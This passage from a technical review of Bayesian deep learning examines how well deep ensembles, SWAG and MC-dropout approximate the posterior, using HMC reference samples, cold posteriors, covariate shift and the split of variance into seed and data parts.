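So each average gives a gain of about 0.1 here, compared with a gain of 2.7 in the 2021 test from using all three averages instead of starts alone. Part of the 0.1 may come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates, since turning dropout off also raised the RMSE from 2.97 to 3.07. On the other five datasets that Maddox and colleagues used, SWAG's gain over the single network ranged from −0.03 to 0.14.

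They also measured how often 95% intervals contained the outcome. On Boston housing the figure was 93.6% for SWAG and 91.3% for the single network, a difference of roughly one neighbourhood in a test split of about 51. They call SWAG considerably better calibrated on four of the six datasets, which seems overstated.

The table isn't a fair ranking of the three methods, because the papers trained their networks differently. Longer training and tuning alone improved MC-dropout's NLL on the energy dataset by 0.78, far more than most differences between methods. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the paper on one newer method had compared fully trained models with dropout scores from the short runs. With longer training and tuning, dropout had a better log-likelihood than the newer method on seven of the nine datasets.

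### Extra spread and the posterior

We can't tell from the 2021 scores whether the extra spread brought the average closer to the posterior. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* where extra spread in SWAG moved the average further away. They generated 500 points from a curve and fitted a straight line with a fixed noise level, a model simple enough that they could compute the exact posterior. They ran SWAG with five final learning rates between 0.001 and 10.

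The highest learning rate gave SWAG its best test log-likelihood and its worst approximation to the posterior. The exact posterior put the slope between −1.96 and −1.79 with 95% probability. SWAG's interval at that rate ran from −4.46 to 0.74, which leaves the sign of the slope uncertain. The straight line misses the curvature, and the fixed noise level doesn't allow for the resulting errors, so a wide spread of slopes accounts for them. In the 2021 test, the spread between networks would account for noise in much the same way.

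Adding the right noise term doesn't completely remove the problem. In another example, the model was correct, including its noise level, but had only ten training points. Some distributions wider than the exact posterior still had a better test log-likelihood, because the posterior's predictions weren't very close to the truth. Widening the distributions further eventually lowered the test log-likelihood.

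For someone who only wants to predict prices, a better forecast is an improvement whatever happens to the posterior. But the natural fix is then to add a noise variance, which takes almost no extra work, and see what the averages contribute after that.

### CIFAR-10

Farina and colleagues also tested their averages on CIFAR-10, where averaging over steps helped most. This result is harder to dismiss than the regression result because an image classifier outputs a probability for each class, so each network can express noise in the labels without averaging.

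Maddox and colleagues also found a large benefit from averaging over steps on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16. Ordinary training gave an NLL of 0.329. Averaging the weights lowered it to 0.262, and tuning the averaged network's temperature lowered it only to 0.248. SWAG reached 0.202, and averaging the predictions of the snapshots directly reached 0.188. Dropout with averaged weights scored 0.233.

Most of SWAG's gain there came from better-calibrated confidence. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy from 93.2% to 93.6% and cut calibration error from 0.048 to 0.016. With the larger WideResNet, which was already better calibrated, SWAG did slightly worse than the averaged weights alone. So averaging over steps probably helps most when the original network is very overconfident, and the 2021 ranking may not hold for other network designs.

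The image experiment is also a weak test of averaging over hyperparameters, because networks trained with such a narrow range of learning rates may not differ much more than networks trained with the same learning rate.

### A fairer regression test

The easiest improvement would be to give all seven averages and a single baseline network a noise term. Each could learn a variance for every input or add one constant chosen on validation data. The constant wouldn't require retraining if the networks' outputs were still available. Each average should also use the same number of sampled networks, so that none scores worse because a handful of outputs happened to agree.

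Training length and tuning must also match. *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019) reports that without tuning, each of its methods with two hidden layers did catastrophically badly on at least one UCI dataset. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) warns against relying too much on the UCI datasets, because the strengths of neural networks matter little on them. However, it also argues that dropping them would leave the field with too few regression tests.

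A method could still have a good NLL and a bad epistemic estimate. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, point out that test outcomes can only be used to check the total uncertainty, so an overestimate of the noise can offset an underestimate of the epistemic part. In one simulation, they left a stretch of inputs with few training points and compared MC-dropout with networks trained on resampled data. The 80% prediction intervals contained 83.1% of outcomes for dropout and 86.8% for resampling, so dropout looked better. But dropout's uncertainty about the true function was smallest where the data were scarce, which is where it should have been largest.

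They suggest simulating outcomes from a known function. For Boston housing, they fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the prices and treated its predictions as the truth. A second forest supplied the noise variance for each neighbourhood. They could then generate new prices for the same neighbourhoods, refit each method 100 times, and count how often its interval contained the true function's value for each neighbourhood.

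The test has to be repeated across datasets because errors at different inputs are related. If the true relation is a straight line through zero and a method's interval for the slope is too low, its intervals for the function are wrong at every input except zero. A perfectly calibrated 95% method would therefore be right at every input on 95% of datasets and wrong at every nonzero input on the rest.

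In this test, both methods' 80% intervals for observed prices had roughly the right coverage overall. The intervals for the true function were too narrow on average with resampling and too wide with MC-dropout. Running all seven of the 2021 averages through the same simulation would directly test whether each added source of spread improves the epistemic estimate. It wouldn't show whether an average matches the posterior, since a method can have good coverage without being Bayesian. To check that, Deshpande and colleagues suggest using models whose posterior can be calculated exactly, or a long Markov chain simulation when it can't.

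## Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Testing Wilson and Izmailov's claim that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian average means comparing the ensembles with that average. Test scores can't replace this comparison, as Deshpande and colleagues' straight-line example showed. For networks that classify photographs, the best substitute for the exact average is a very long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a Markov chain method whose samples converge to the exact posterior if it runs long enough.

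### How the sampler works

HMC treats the weights θ as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape. The height of the landscape is −f(θ), where

f(θ) = log p(D|θ) + log p(θ),

so plausible weights lie in the valleys. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Give the particle a random push by drawing a momentum m, with one standard Gaussian number per weight.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps of size Δ. Each step updates m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(θ), then θ ← θ + Δm, then m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(θ) again.
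3. Accept the final weights θ′ and momentum m′ with probability min{1, exp[f(θ′) − f(θ) + ½‖m‖² − ½‖m′‖²]}. Otherwise keep the old weights and count them again.

If the motion is simulated perfectly, the height plus ½‖m‖² never changes, so the exponent is zero and the particle always moves. The third step corrects for the errors introduced by simulating the motion in finite time steps.

Suppose there is one weight, and its posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation α. The particle then swings back and forth like a pendulum:

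θ(t) = θ₀ cos(t/α) + α m₀ sin(t/α).

At time t = πα/2 the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the particle is at αm₀. Since m₀ is drawn fresh from a standard Gaussian, αm₀ is an exact posterior draw that doesn't depend on the starting point. Gradient descent would instead have converged to 0.

### The 2021 reference posterior

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on realistic networks. They set the trajectory length to πα/2, where α is the prior's standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, the prior variance was 1/5 and the step size was 0.00001, so each sample took 70,248 steps. Every step requires the gradient on the whole training set, because small batches would add noise and change the distribution being sampled. Larger steps would require less computation, but in a trial with steps 50 times as large, the average acceptance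 probability fell from 72% to 12.5%. (The paper's printed acceptance rule divides one log density by another, which must be a misprint for the difference.)

The main network was a 20-layer residual network trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Izmailov and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch. They also left out random cropping and flipping, which don't fit a clean definition of the likelihood. They ran three chains from different starting points, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks. Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for their ordinary training. They also ran HMC on CIFAR-100, film reviews and five UCI regression datasets.

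No test can prove that a chain has converged, but chains from different starts should at least agree. The usual check is a statistic called R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. For three long chains it is roughly

R̂ ≈ 1 + (4/3) · (variance of the chains' averages)/(variance within a chain).

A value below 1.1 therefore means that the first variance is less than 7.5% of the second. 91% of the predicted probabilities passed this test on CIFAR-10, and 98% did on film reviews. Most individual weights also passed, but the statistic was very large for some of them, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space. This matters less for predictions, because very different weights can give the same function.

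R̂ can also fail to detect that the chains have missed a basin. In the two-basin example, if three chains start at random and never cross the ridge, they all end in the same basin with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. R̂ would then be close to 1, which normally indicates convergence, but the prediction would be 0.9 or 0.2 instead of 0.38.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the released CIFAR-10 samples and found that all three chains chose the same class on 90% of the ordinary test images, but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of corrupted image. Having too few samples doesn't explain this, because artificial chains made by resampling the first chain agreed at least 94% of the time. So the chains had not explored the same set of predictions, and a fourth would probably have found new ones. There is some evidence that this matters little for performance.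 Izmailov and colleagues found that splitting a fixed amount of computation among two or three chains was only slightly better than running one. In an example in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), combining ten HMC runs didn't help to cover more of the posterior's peaks. But neither result shows that the chains have converged. The HMC reference seems good enough to detect large differences on ordinary images, but is much less reliable on corrupted ones.

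### Distances from the reference

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation compares the probabilities themselves. For one image it is

½ Σⱼ |p_HMC(class j) − p_method(class j)|,

which they average over the test images. In the two-basin example, the total variation between the ensemble's 0.67 and the posterior's 0.38 is 0.29.

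The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 and for versions of its test images with 16 kinds of corruption. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. Mean-field variational inference fits a separate Gaussian to each weight. The last three methods follow noisy gradients computed on small batches. SGLD is a form of Langevin dynamics, SGHMC adds momentum, and the cyclical version also repeatedly raises and lowers the step size.

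| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
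| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |

On ordinary images, the ensemble covers about two-thirds of the distance between a single network's 0.190 and the 0.074 that separates the HMC chains from one another. It is clearly closer to HMC than mean-field inference is, which people rarely hesitate to call Bayesian. In Izmailov and colleagues' own figures for CIFAR-10, SGLD and SGHMC do slightly better than the ensemble on total variation, although they write the reverse. Overall, 50 networks trained from random starts come about as close to HMC as the simpler stochastic samplers do. This is decent support for Wilson and Izmailov, but the ensemble still chooses a different class from HMC on 8.5% of ordinary images and on about a fifth of corrupted ones.

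Of the three methods, Izmailov and colleagues measured the distance from HMC only for deep ensembles. They didn't test MC-dropout. SWAG appears only in the regression scores, which they copied from an earlier paper, and these compare predictions with outcomes rather than with HMC's predictions.

A competition at NeurIPS 2021 used HMC samples as the target and attracted hundreds of submissions. Its web page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), lists tasks including CIFAR-10, medical images and UCI regression with gaps in the data. According to *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), every winning entry used a new approximation that covers several peaks of the posterior. This supports the idea that covering several peaks matters, although plain deep ensembles were among the baselines rather than the winners.

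### SWAG and MC-dropout against the same samples

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) compared all three methods with the released Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples for CIFAR-10. The table gives their results on ordinary test images. Average confidence can be calculated from their accuracy and calibration figures.

| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | Agreement | Total variation | NLL |
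|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5% | 97.0% | 90.6% | 0.172 | 0.296 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 0.144 | 0.174 |
| MC-dropout | 92.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.132 | 0.216 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 87.9% | 91.0% | 0.130 | 0.250 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 94.1% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 0.116 | 0.186 |
| MultiSWAG | 94.0% | 84.1% | 92.7% | 0.107 | 0.258 |
| HMC | 90.3% | 83.5% | 100% | 0 | 0.320 |

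Seligmann and colleagues conclude that SWAG and MC-dropout approximate the posterior better than a deep ensemble does, and that ensembles of SWAG or MC-dropout models do better still. The first conclusion depends on the measure, because the deep ensemble scores higher on agreement than single-run SWAG or MC-dropout. The second fits Balabanov and colleagues' finding about dropout ensembles.

Total variation is very sensitive to confidence. For any image, it is at least as large as the difference between the two methods' highest probabilities. The deep ensemble is on average 10.6 percentage points more confident than HMC, so its average total variation of 0.144 could not have been below 0.106. SWAG's gap in confidence is only 4.4 points. Raising the ensemble's temperature would lower its confidence and probably bring it closer to HMC without changing any of its networks. SWAG's advantage is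 therefore weak evidence that a Gaussian around one solution captures the posterior's shape.

NLL and total variation rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Among the methods that average, the deep ensemble is furthest from HMC and has the best NLL, while MultiSWAG is closest and has the worst. HMC has a worse NLL than a single network. But this is not a fair test of the posterior, because Seligmann and colleagues' single network was 92.5% accurate, while Izmailov and colleagues' 2021 network was only 83.4% accurate. Seligmann and colleagues' training must have had some advantage that HMC lacked, perhaps random changes to the training images. When Izmailov and colleagues gave every method the same data, HMC had the best accuracy and NLL on ordinary images.

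More recent comparisons often return to scoring predictions. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), for example, compares SWAG and deep ensembles with a new low-rank posterior on NLL and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) says MC-dropout is unlikely to converge to the true posterior, which is surely right when the dropout rate is fixed.

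### Why the posterior fails on corrupted images

The 2021 study's most awkward result is that HMC did poorly on corrupted images. Its chain of 240 networks, which took an enormous amount of computation to produce, was on average no more accurate than one ordinary network and six points less accurate than the deep ensemble. At high levels of corruption it was less accurate than the single network, with 44% against 69% for the strongest pixelation.

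*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces the failure to weights that the training data don't constrain. In the standard dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. The weights attached to them therefore never affect the training loss, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each posterior sample has random weights there, which harm predictions only when noise makes the corner pixels nonzero.

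Suppose a hidden unit outputs max(0, wx), where x is the corner pixel and w has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation α. With the usual weight penalty, ordinary training pushes w to zero, so the unit outputs zero however bright the pixel is. Under the posterior, the unit's average output is αx/√(2π), or about 0.4αx, so noise in the pixel reaches the rest of the network. Averaging over w doesn't cancel this noise, because the unit sets to zero the negative values of wx that would have balanced the positive ones. In the earlier two-weight linear example, the positive and negative values do cancel, so the unknown weight widens the predictive distribution without shifting its mean.

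The same thing happens whenever some linear combination of the inputs is constant across the training data. For convolutional layers, the condition applies to the small image patches that each filter covers. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked this by adding noise to images of digits only along directions in which the training images barely vary. The Bayesian average lost accuracy, while ordinary training was very robust. The theory also correctly predicts that noise does more damage than rotation or shearing, which mostly preserve these linear relations.

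Deep ensembles avoid HMC's trouble with the corner pixels because every member is a network trained in the ordinary way. SWAG and MC-dropout stay close to ordinary training too, since SWAG's samples come from the path of one such run and MC-dropout only modifies the training. This protection comes from an error in approximating the posterior. The weight penalty that removed the correct spread in the two-weight example makes the ensemble less Bayesian, but also makes it ignore the corner pixels. Without a penalty, the weights on those pixels would keep their random starting values and could cause the same trouble as in HMC.

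The prior is largely at fault, rather than Bayesian averaging. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried a prior for the first-layer weights with covariance aΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, a sets the scale and ε is tiny. This prior allows the weights almost no variation in directions where the inputs don't vary. With it, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted images, although it still did worse than ordinary training on images with altered contrast. Heavier-tailed priors that didn't depend on the inputs didn't solve the problem.

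The failure also affects accuracy more than the ability to flag unfamiliar images. In the 2021 study, HMC detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.853 for the deep ensemble. At the highest corruption level in Seligmann and colleagues' tests, HMC was less accurate than their single network (59.2% against 68.9%). It still had a better NLL (1.225 against 1.494) because the single network was overconfident. The deep ensemble beat both, with an accuracy of 73.3% and an NLL of 0.937.

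Closeness to the posterior and good uncertainty estimates are different goals, and they sometimes conflict. On corrupted images, cyclical SGHMC is closer to HMC than SGLD is, but less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that if a supposedly Bayesian method does well on such images, it may be because it approximates the posterior poorly. A hospital that worries about noisy scanners should choose a method by its scores on noisy scans. Distance from the posterior is the right measure for someone who wants to know what a particular prior and likelihood imply.

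### Cold posteriors and the choice of target

A related dispute is whether the ordinary posterior is the right target even on familiar data. A tempered posterior is

p_T(θ|D) ∝ [p(D|θ) p(θ)]^(1/T).

Bayes' rule corresponds to a temperature of T = 1. A "cold" posterior has T below 1, which concentrates it on the best-fitting weights. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and others reported that cold posteriors predicted much better than the ordinary posterior, which did worse than a single trained network.

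Izmailov and colleagues attribute this mostly to data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images. They reran the earlier code with the same normalisation as in their own network. Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation, but reduced it from 84.3% to 80.8% without. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes a plausible mechanism, in which a naive treatment of augmentation undercounts the data and so makes the likelihood too weak, and cooling strengthens it again. This can't fully explain the effect, since the paper also cites a more principled treatment of augmentation under which the effect remained.

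Approximate inference can also produce the cold posterior effect. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested several approximate methods without data augmentation, under four families of prior. The results depended heavily on the method and little on the family of prior. Mean-field inference benefited strongly from cooling, and the results for the Laplace approximation varied. So an improvement from cooling an approximate method doesn't show that the exact posterior is too wide.

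*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior under a different prior and likelihood, so cooling can be consistent with Bayes' rule. For example, in regression with a fixed Gaussian noise variance σ² and prior variance α², raising both Gaussians to the power 1/T changes their variances to Tσ² and Tα². At T = 0.1, the cold posterior is exactly the ordinary posterior with both variances ten times smaller. If the original noise variance was too large, the cold posterior is the better target. The HMC distances for CIFAR-10 are all measured from one target posterior, with a Gaussian prior of variance 1/5, no augmentation and T = 1. A method's rank could change under a different target.

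## Retraining on resampled data: what random seeds miss

A deep ensemble can miss all of the uncertainty in a simple regression problem. Suppose a model predicts wx, where w is its only weight, and is trained on ten points, all at x = 1. Each outcome is the true weight plus noise of variance 1. The squared loss is lowest when w equals the average of the ten outcomes. If that average is 2, gradient descent ends at 2 from every start, so all members of an ensemble are identical. But ten noisy measurements still leave the weight uncertain. With a very broad prior, its posterior has mean 2 and variance 1/10 = 0.1.

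Retraining on resampled data recovers this uncertainty. In the standard procedure, the bootstrap, we draw ten points from the original ten with replacement, refit the model, and repeat many times. The refitted weights have a variance of about 0.1.

Random starts can capture posterior spread that resampling misses. In the earlier two-weight example, training never changed w₂, so random starts gave it the right posterior spread, but resampling the same data could not have moved it. We can put the ten noisy points at x = (1, 0) in that model and draw the starting value of w₂ from a Gaussian with variance 1, which is also its prior.

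| New input | Posterior variance of the output | Variance from random starts | Variance from new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Here the variances from the two sources add up to the posterior variance. The random starts account for none of it at inputs like the training data and all of it at inputs where the training data don't constrain the prediction.

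### The seed part and the data part

The same split works for any training procedure. Let f be a trained network's output at some input, s the seed and D the training set. By the law of total variance,

Var(f) = E_D[Var_s(f | D)] + Var_D(E_s[f | D]).

The first term, the seed part, is the variance between runs on one dataset, averaged over datasets. The second, the data part, is the variance between datasets after averaging over seeds. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, call these procedural variability and data variability. A deep ensemble trains every member on the same data, so the spread of its predictions can estimate only the seed part.

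Measuring both the data variance and the seed variance requires training many networks, with several seeds on each of several datasets. Averaging over k seeds leaves 1/k of the seed variance in each dataset's average, so the variance between those averages overestimates the data variance by that amount unless one subtracts it.

### Ensembles against repeated experiments

Jiménez and colleagues did this on their synthetic curve, the one with rapid wiggles on the left and heavy noise on the right. The exact relation is

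y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise of variance x⁴.

Since they knew the relation, they could generate as many datasets as they liked. They drew 20, trained ten networks on each, and used the variance across all 200 networks as a reference. They then compared it with the epistemic variance from several methods, each using only one dataset.

| Training points | Reference | Ensemble of ten | Bootstrapped ensemble | MC-dropout |
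|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

The ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 data points and about a third with 500. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the ensemble captures only the variance due to random seeds. When they removed the variance due to the data from the reference, the two values were much closer.

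That can't be the whole explanation, though. They also found that the seed part was larger than the data part at almost every input. If this also holds for the averages, the seed part with 100 points was above 0.02, and the ensemble recovered about a third of it at most. Training length may account for some of the gap, since the reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data and the ensembles for 50, 250 or 500. The bootstrapped ensemble is odd too. It varies both the seed and the data, yet its variance was no higher than the plain ensemble's. (MC-dropout's variance hardly fell when the data grew fivefold, as one would expect from a fixed dropout rate.)

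Their second test, on New York taxi trips, is cleaner. They divided 1.2 million trips into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of trip duration. From the differences they list, the total variance works out to 0.0129, of which 0.0096 is the seed part and 0.0033 the data part. An ensemble trained on a similar amount of data had a variance of 0.0083, so it captured most of the seed part and 64% of the total. It underestimated the total on between 70% and 80% of test trips (the text and a figure caption disagree).

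Even 0.0033 may overstate the data variance. With five seeds per subset, a fifth of the seed variance, about 0.0019, would remain in the subset averages. Unless Jiménez and colleagues corrected for this, more than half of the 0.0033 is seed variance.

### Errors that every network shares

Changing the seed or resampling the data cannot reveal an error that every network makes. In the earlier one-weight model, if the true weight is 2 and we add a penalty that halves the fitted weight, refitting on new data gives weights around 1 with a variance of 0.025, a quarter of the variance without the penalty. The penalty makes the prediction worse but reduces the apparent epistemic uncertainty.

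If the model also learns a noise variance, the missing error ends up there. For a fixed prediction f̂(x), the Gaussian NLL is lowest when the variance equals the mean squared miss, which is

(f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ²(x),

where f is the true function and σ² the true noise variance. (The main text of Jiménez and colleagues' paper has a version that counts the noise twice, but their appendix has the right one.) In the example the learned noise variance is about 1² + 1 = 2, twice the truth. Someone who reads the split literally would conclude that the outcomes are very noisy and that nothing can be done about it, when dropping the penalty would remove the shared error.

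The total predictive variance is still about right, so the NLL doesn't reveal the problem. Repeated measurements at the same input would separate the noise from the error, but most datasets don't include them.

On the synthetic curve with 100 points, the ensemble's predictions were off by 0.147 on average. The square of that error, about 0.022, is three times the ensemble's epistemic variance. On the taxi data, the ensemble's average noise variance was within 0.3% of the value from networks trained on all 1.2 million trips. This match is only partly reassuring, because errors in different regions can cancel in an average, and the networks trained on all the trips may make some of the same mistakes. Jiménez and colleagues report a larger gap in the region where the model was most wrong.

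They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This fits the ensemble results, but an estimate can also be too high. In their synthetic test with 100 points, a short HMC run gave a variance of 2.131, about fifty times the reference.

### The bootstrap estimator

Jain and Bates look at much the same split and draw a far more favourable conclusion. They work with classifiers and measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. Their bootstrap estimator has three steps:

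1. Give each training example a random positive weight, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, so that some examples count for more than others.
2. Train a network to maximise the weighted log-likelihood.
3. Repeat B times and compute the mutual information from the B networks' predictions.

They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the true Bayesian mutual information tends to 1 as the dataset grows. The proof shows that both have the same leading term. With two classes, if the predicted probability is p and its variance is V, that term is

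V / (2p(1 − p)).

For example, after 100 flips of a coin, the posterior variance of its probability of heads is about p(1 − p)/100, so the mutual information is about 1/200 = 0.005 nats. The bootstrap variance is nearly the same, so it gives nearly the same mutual information. More generally, with enough data and a well-behaved model, the prior has little effect and the posterior is close to a Gaussian whose width matches the scatter of the best fit over repeated datasets.

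A neural network's prediction also depends on the seed, so Jain and Bates split the estimator into a data part and a seed part, as with the variance. A deep ensemble's mutual information has the same form as the seed part but uses the original data instead of reweighted data. Jain and Bates measured all three on four tasks, using 25 reweighted datasets with 25 seeds each (ten datasets with ten seeds each for ImageNet).

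| Task | Training examples | Data part ÷ seed part | Ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation, ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, shrunken images | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News, article topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The data part is about 10% of the total on CIFAR-10 and 40% on the skin lesions. These ratios are slopes of lines fitted across the test examples. The two correlated quantities differ only in the weights on the training examples, so the correlations of about 0.95 show only that reweighting hardly changes how sensitive the networks are to the seed, and don't test the ensemble against anything Bayesian.

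Leftover seed variance makes the data-to-seed ratio too high by roughly 1/25 on three of the tasks and 1/10 on ImageNet. Correcting for this would lower the ratio to about 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.20 on ImageNet. Another feature of the method pushes the ratio in the opposite direction.

Reweighting the training points probably makes the ratio too low. Suppose a two-weight linear model has training points (1, 0) with outcome 3 and (0, 1) with outcome 5. Weights of 3 and 5 fit both points exactly, and they remain the solution for any positive importance given to each point. But if the outcomes have noise of variance 1, each fitted weight would have variance 1 across fresh draws of the outcomes. A network that can fit its whole training set has the same problem, since reweighting the examples doesn't change which networks fit all of them.

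Jain and Bates chose positive weights so that each network would still train on every example. With ordinary resampling, the ratio rose to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on AG News but fell slightly to 0.61 on the skin lesions. The seed part was still larger in every case, including when they cut CIFAR-10 to 5% of its size, which gave a ratio of 0.21.

The numbers depend on how the networks are trained. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 passes through the data and averaged 83% accuracy, while their ensemble reached 89%. This large gain suggests the networks were unusually sensitive to the seed.

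Jain and Bates also tried to estimate the data part without retraining, using influence functions, which estimate how one trained network's weights would change if some examples counted for more. On handwritten digits, the resulting mutual information was about ten times smaller than MC-dropout's. They suspect the gap arises because a single network has no seed variance. The dropout rate of 0.5 is a more likely reason, since MC-dropout also uses a single network and its masks don't reproduce the variation between seeds.

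### Most of it, or not enough

Jain and Bates think the results justify deep ensembles, which capture the larger part of a theoretically grounded estimate. Jiménez and colleagues call the estimates fundamentally incomplete. But their measurements barely conflict. The taxi data give a data-to-seed ratio of about 0.34 before any correction, well inside Jain and Bates's range.

How much the missing data part matters depends on how the uncertainty estimate is used. Someone who wants to send the most uncertain scans to a doctor only needs to rank them correctly. Jiménez and colleagues found the two parts strongly correlated on their synthetic curve, so adding the data part might change the ranking very little. Intervals also depend on the size of the uncertainty. If a data-to-seed ratio of 0.66 held for variances and everything were Gaussian, a 95% interval based on the seed part alone would have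 about 87% coverage. At a ratio of 0.11, coverage would be about 94%, and the shortfall would hardly justify retraining hundreds of networks.

However, the seed part isn't always the larger one, since it is exactly zero in the one-weight example. It's large in these experiments because the networks are flexible and training is erratic. A small model with a single well-defined optimum needs the bootstrap.

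"Larger part" also refers to the bootstrap total, which leaves out shared errors and approximates the Bayesian quantity well only if the theorem applies.

### Where the theorem applies

The theorem does not seem to cover the seed part. It assumes that only one setting of the weights is optimal, and that training gets close enough to it for the remaining average gradient to be negligible compared with 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Two runs on the same data with different seeds then end much closer together than 1/√n, so the seed part shrinks faster than 1/n, while the total shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With enough data, the seed part should be a vanishing share of the total, as in the one-weight example.

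Under the theorem, the bootstrap is correct when seeds hardly matter, but in the experiments seeds accounted for between 60% and 90% of the total. Jain and Bates combine the two results to argue that ensembles capture most of an estimate that is correct for large datasets. The argument fails because the theorem's conditions rule out seed effects as large as those in the experiments.

They acknowledge that the theorem holds only in the limit of large datasets and that it is doubtful that deep networks have a single optimal setting. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) raises the same concern about results of this type, which require a unique best setting at least locally, while symmetries and redundant weights are everywhere in neural networks. The problem here is runs that end at different functions, since symmetries alone don't change the predictions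 and so add nothing to the seed part.

Even without the theorem, the full bootstrap, which also varies the seeds, estimates how much a prediction would change if someone collected new data and trained again. That estimate is useful, but it isn't a posterior.

### What a larger ensemble averages away

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, say that disagreement between random starts mainly reflects sensitivity to optimisation rather than uncertainty from "more substantive sources". Huang and colleagues' formula for the variance of an average over m networks seems to support them:

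variance of the average = data part + (seed part)/m.

Suppose a single network's prediction has a variance of 1, with 0.9 from the random seed and 0.1 from the training data. Averaging ten networks trained on the same data reduces the variance to 0.19, and with unlimited networks it would be 0.1. The disagreement between members stays at 0.9 however many there are, because it measures only the variance from the seed. It leaves out the variance from the data, which averaging can't reduce.

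Huang and colleagues ran simulations that fit the formula fairly well. They trained very wide networks on 1,024 points from a known function of four inputs, with almost no noise. In units of 10⁻⁵, the mean squared error was 22.3 for one network, 16.5 for the average of two and 8.5 for the average of five. A method designed to remove the seed part entirely had an error of 4.2. If 4.2 is the error that averaging can't remove, the formula predicts 13.3 for two networks and 7.8 for five.

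Their method needs only two networks. It trains one as usual, trains a second from the same starting weights with every label set to zero, and subtracts the second network's output from the first's. In the noiseless two-weight example, training from (u, v) on the point (1, 0) with outcome 3 gives the weights (3, v). Training with the label set to zero gives (0, v). At the new input (1, 2), the difference in outputs is (3 + 2v) − 2v = 3, which doesn't depend on the random start. For very wide networks, this difference equals the average of an infinite ensemble.

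Huang and colleagues then built confidence intervals from the data part alone, using as few as four networks. Across 16 combinations of dataset size and number of inputs, 95% intervals built by splitting the data into batches contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. Coverage was 97% to 100% for a low-compute form of the bootstrap and 86% to 99% for MC-dropout. So an interval apparently doesn't need to account for the seeds if their effect has been averaged away.

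But the test point was in the middle of the training data. At (1, 2) in the two-weight example, the same method would predict 3 on every noiseless dataset, with a zero-width interval, even though the data contain no information about w₂. The spread across random starts reflected this uncertainty, but the subtraction removed it along with the noise.

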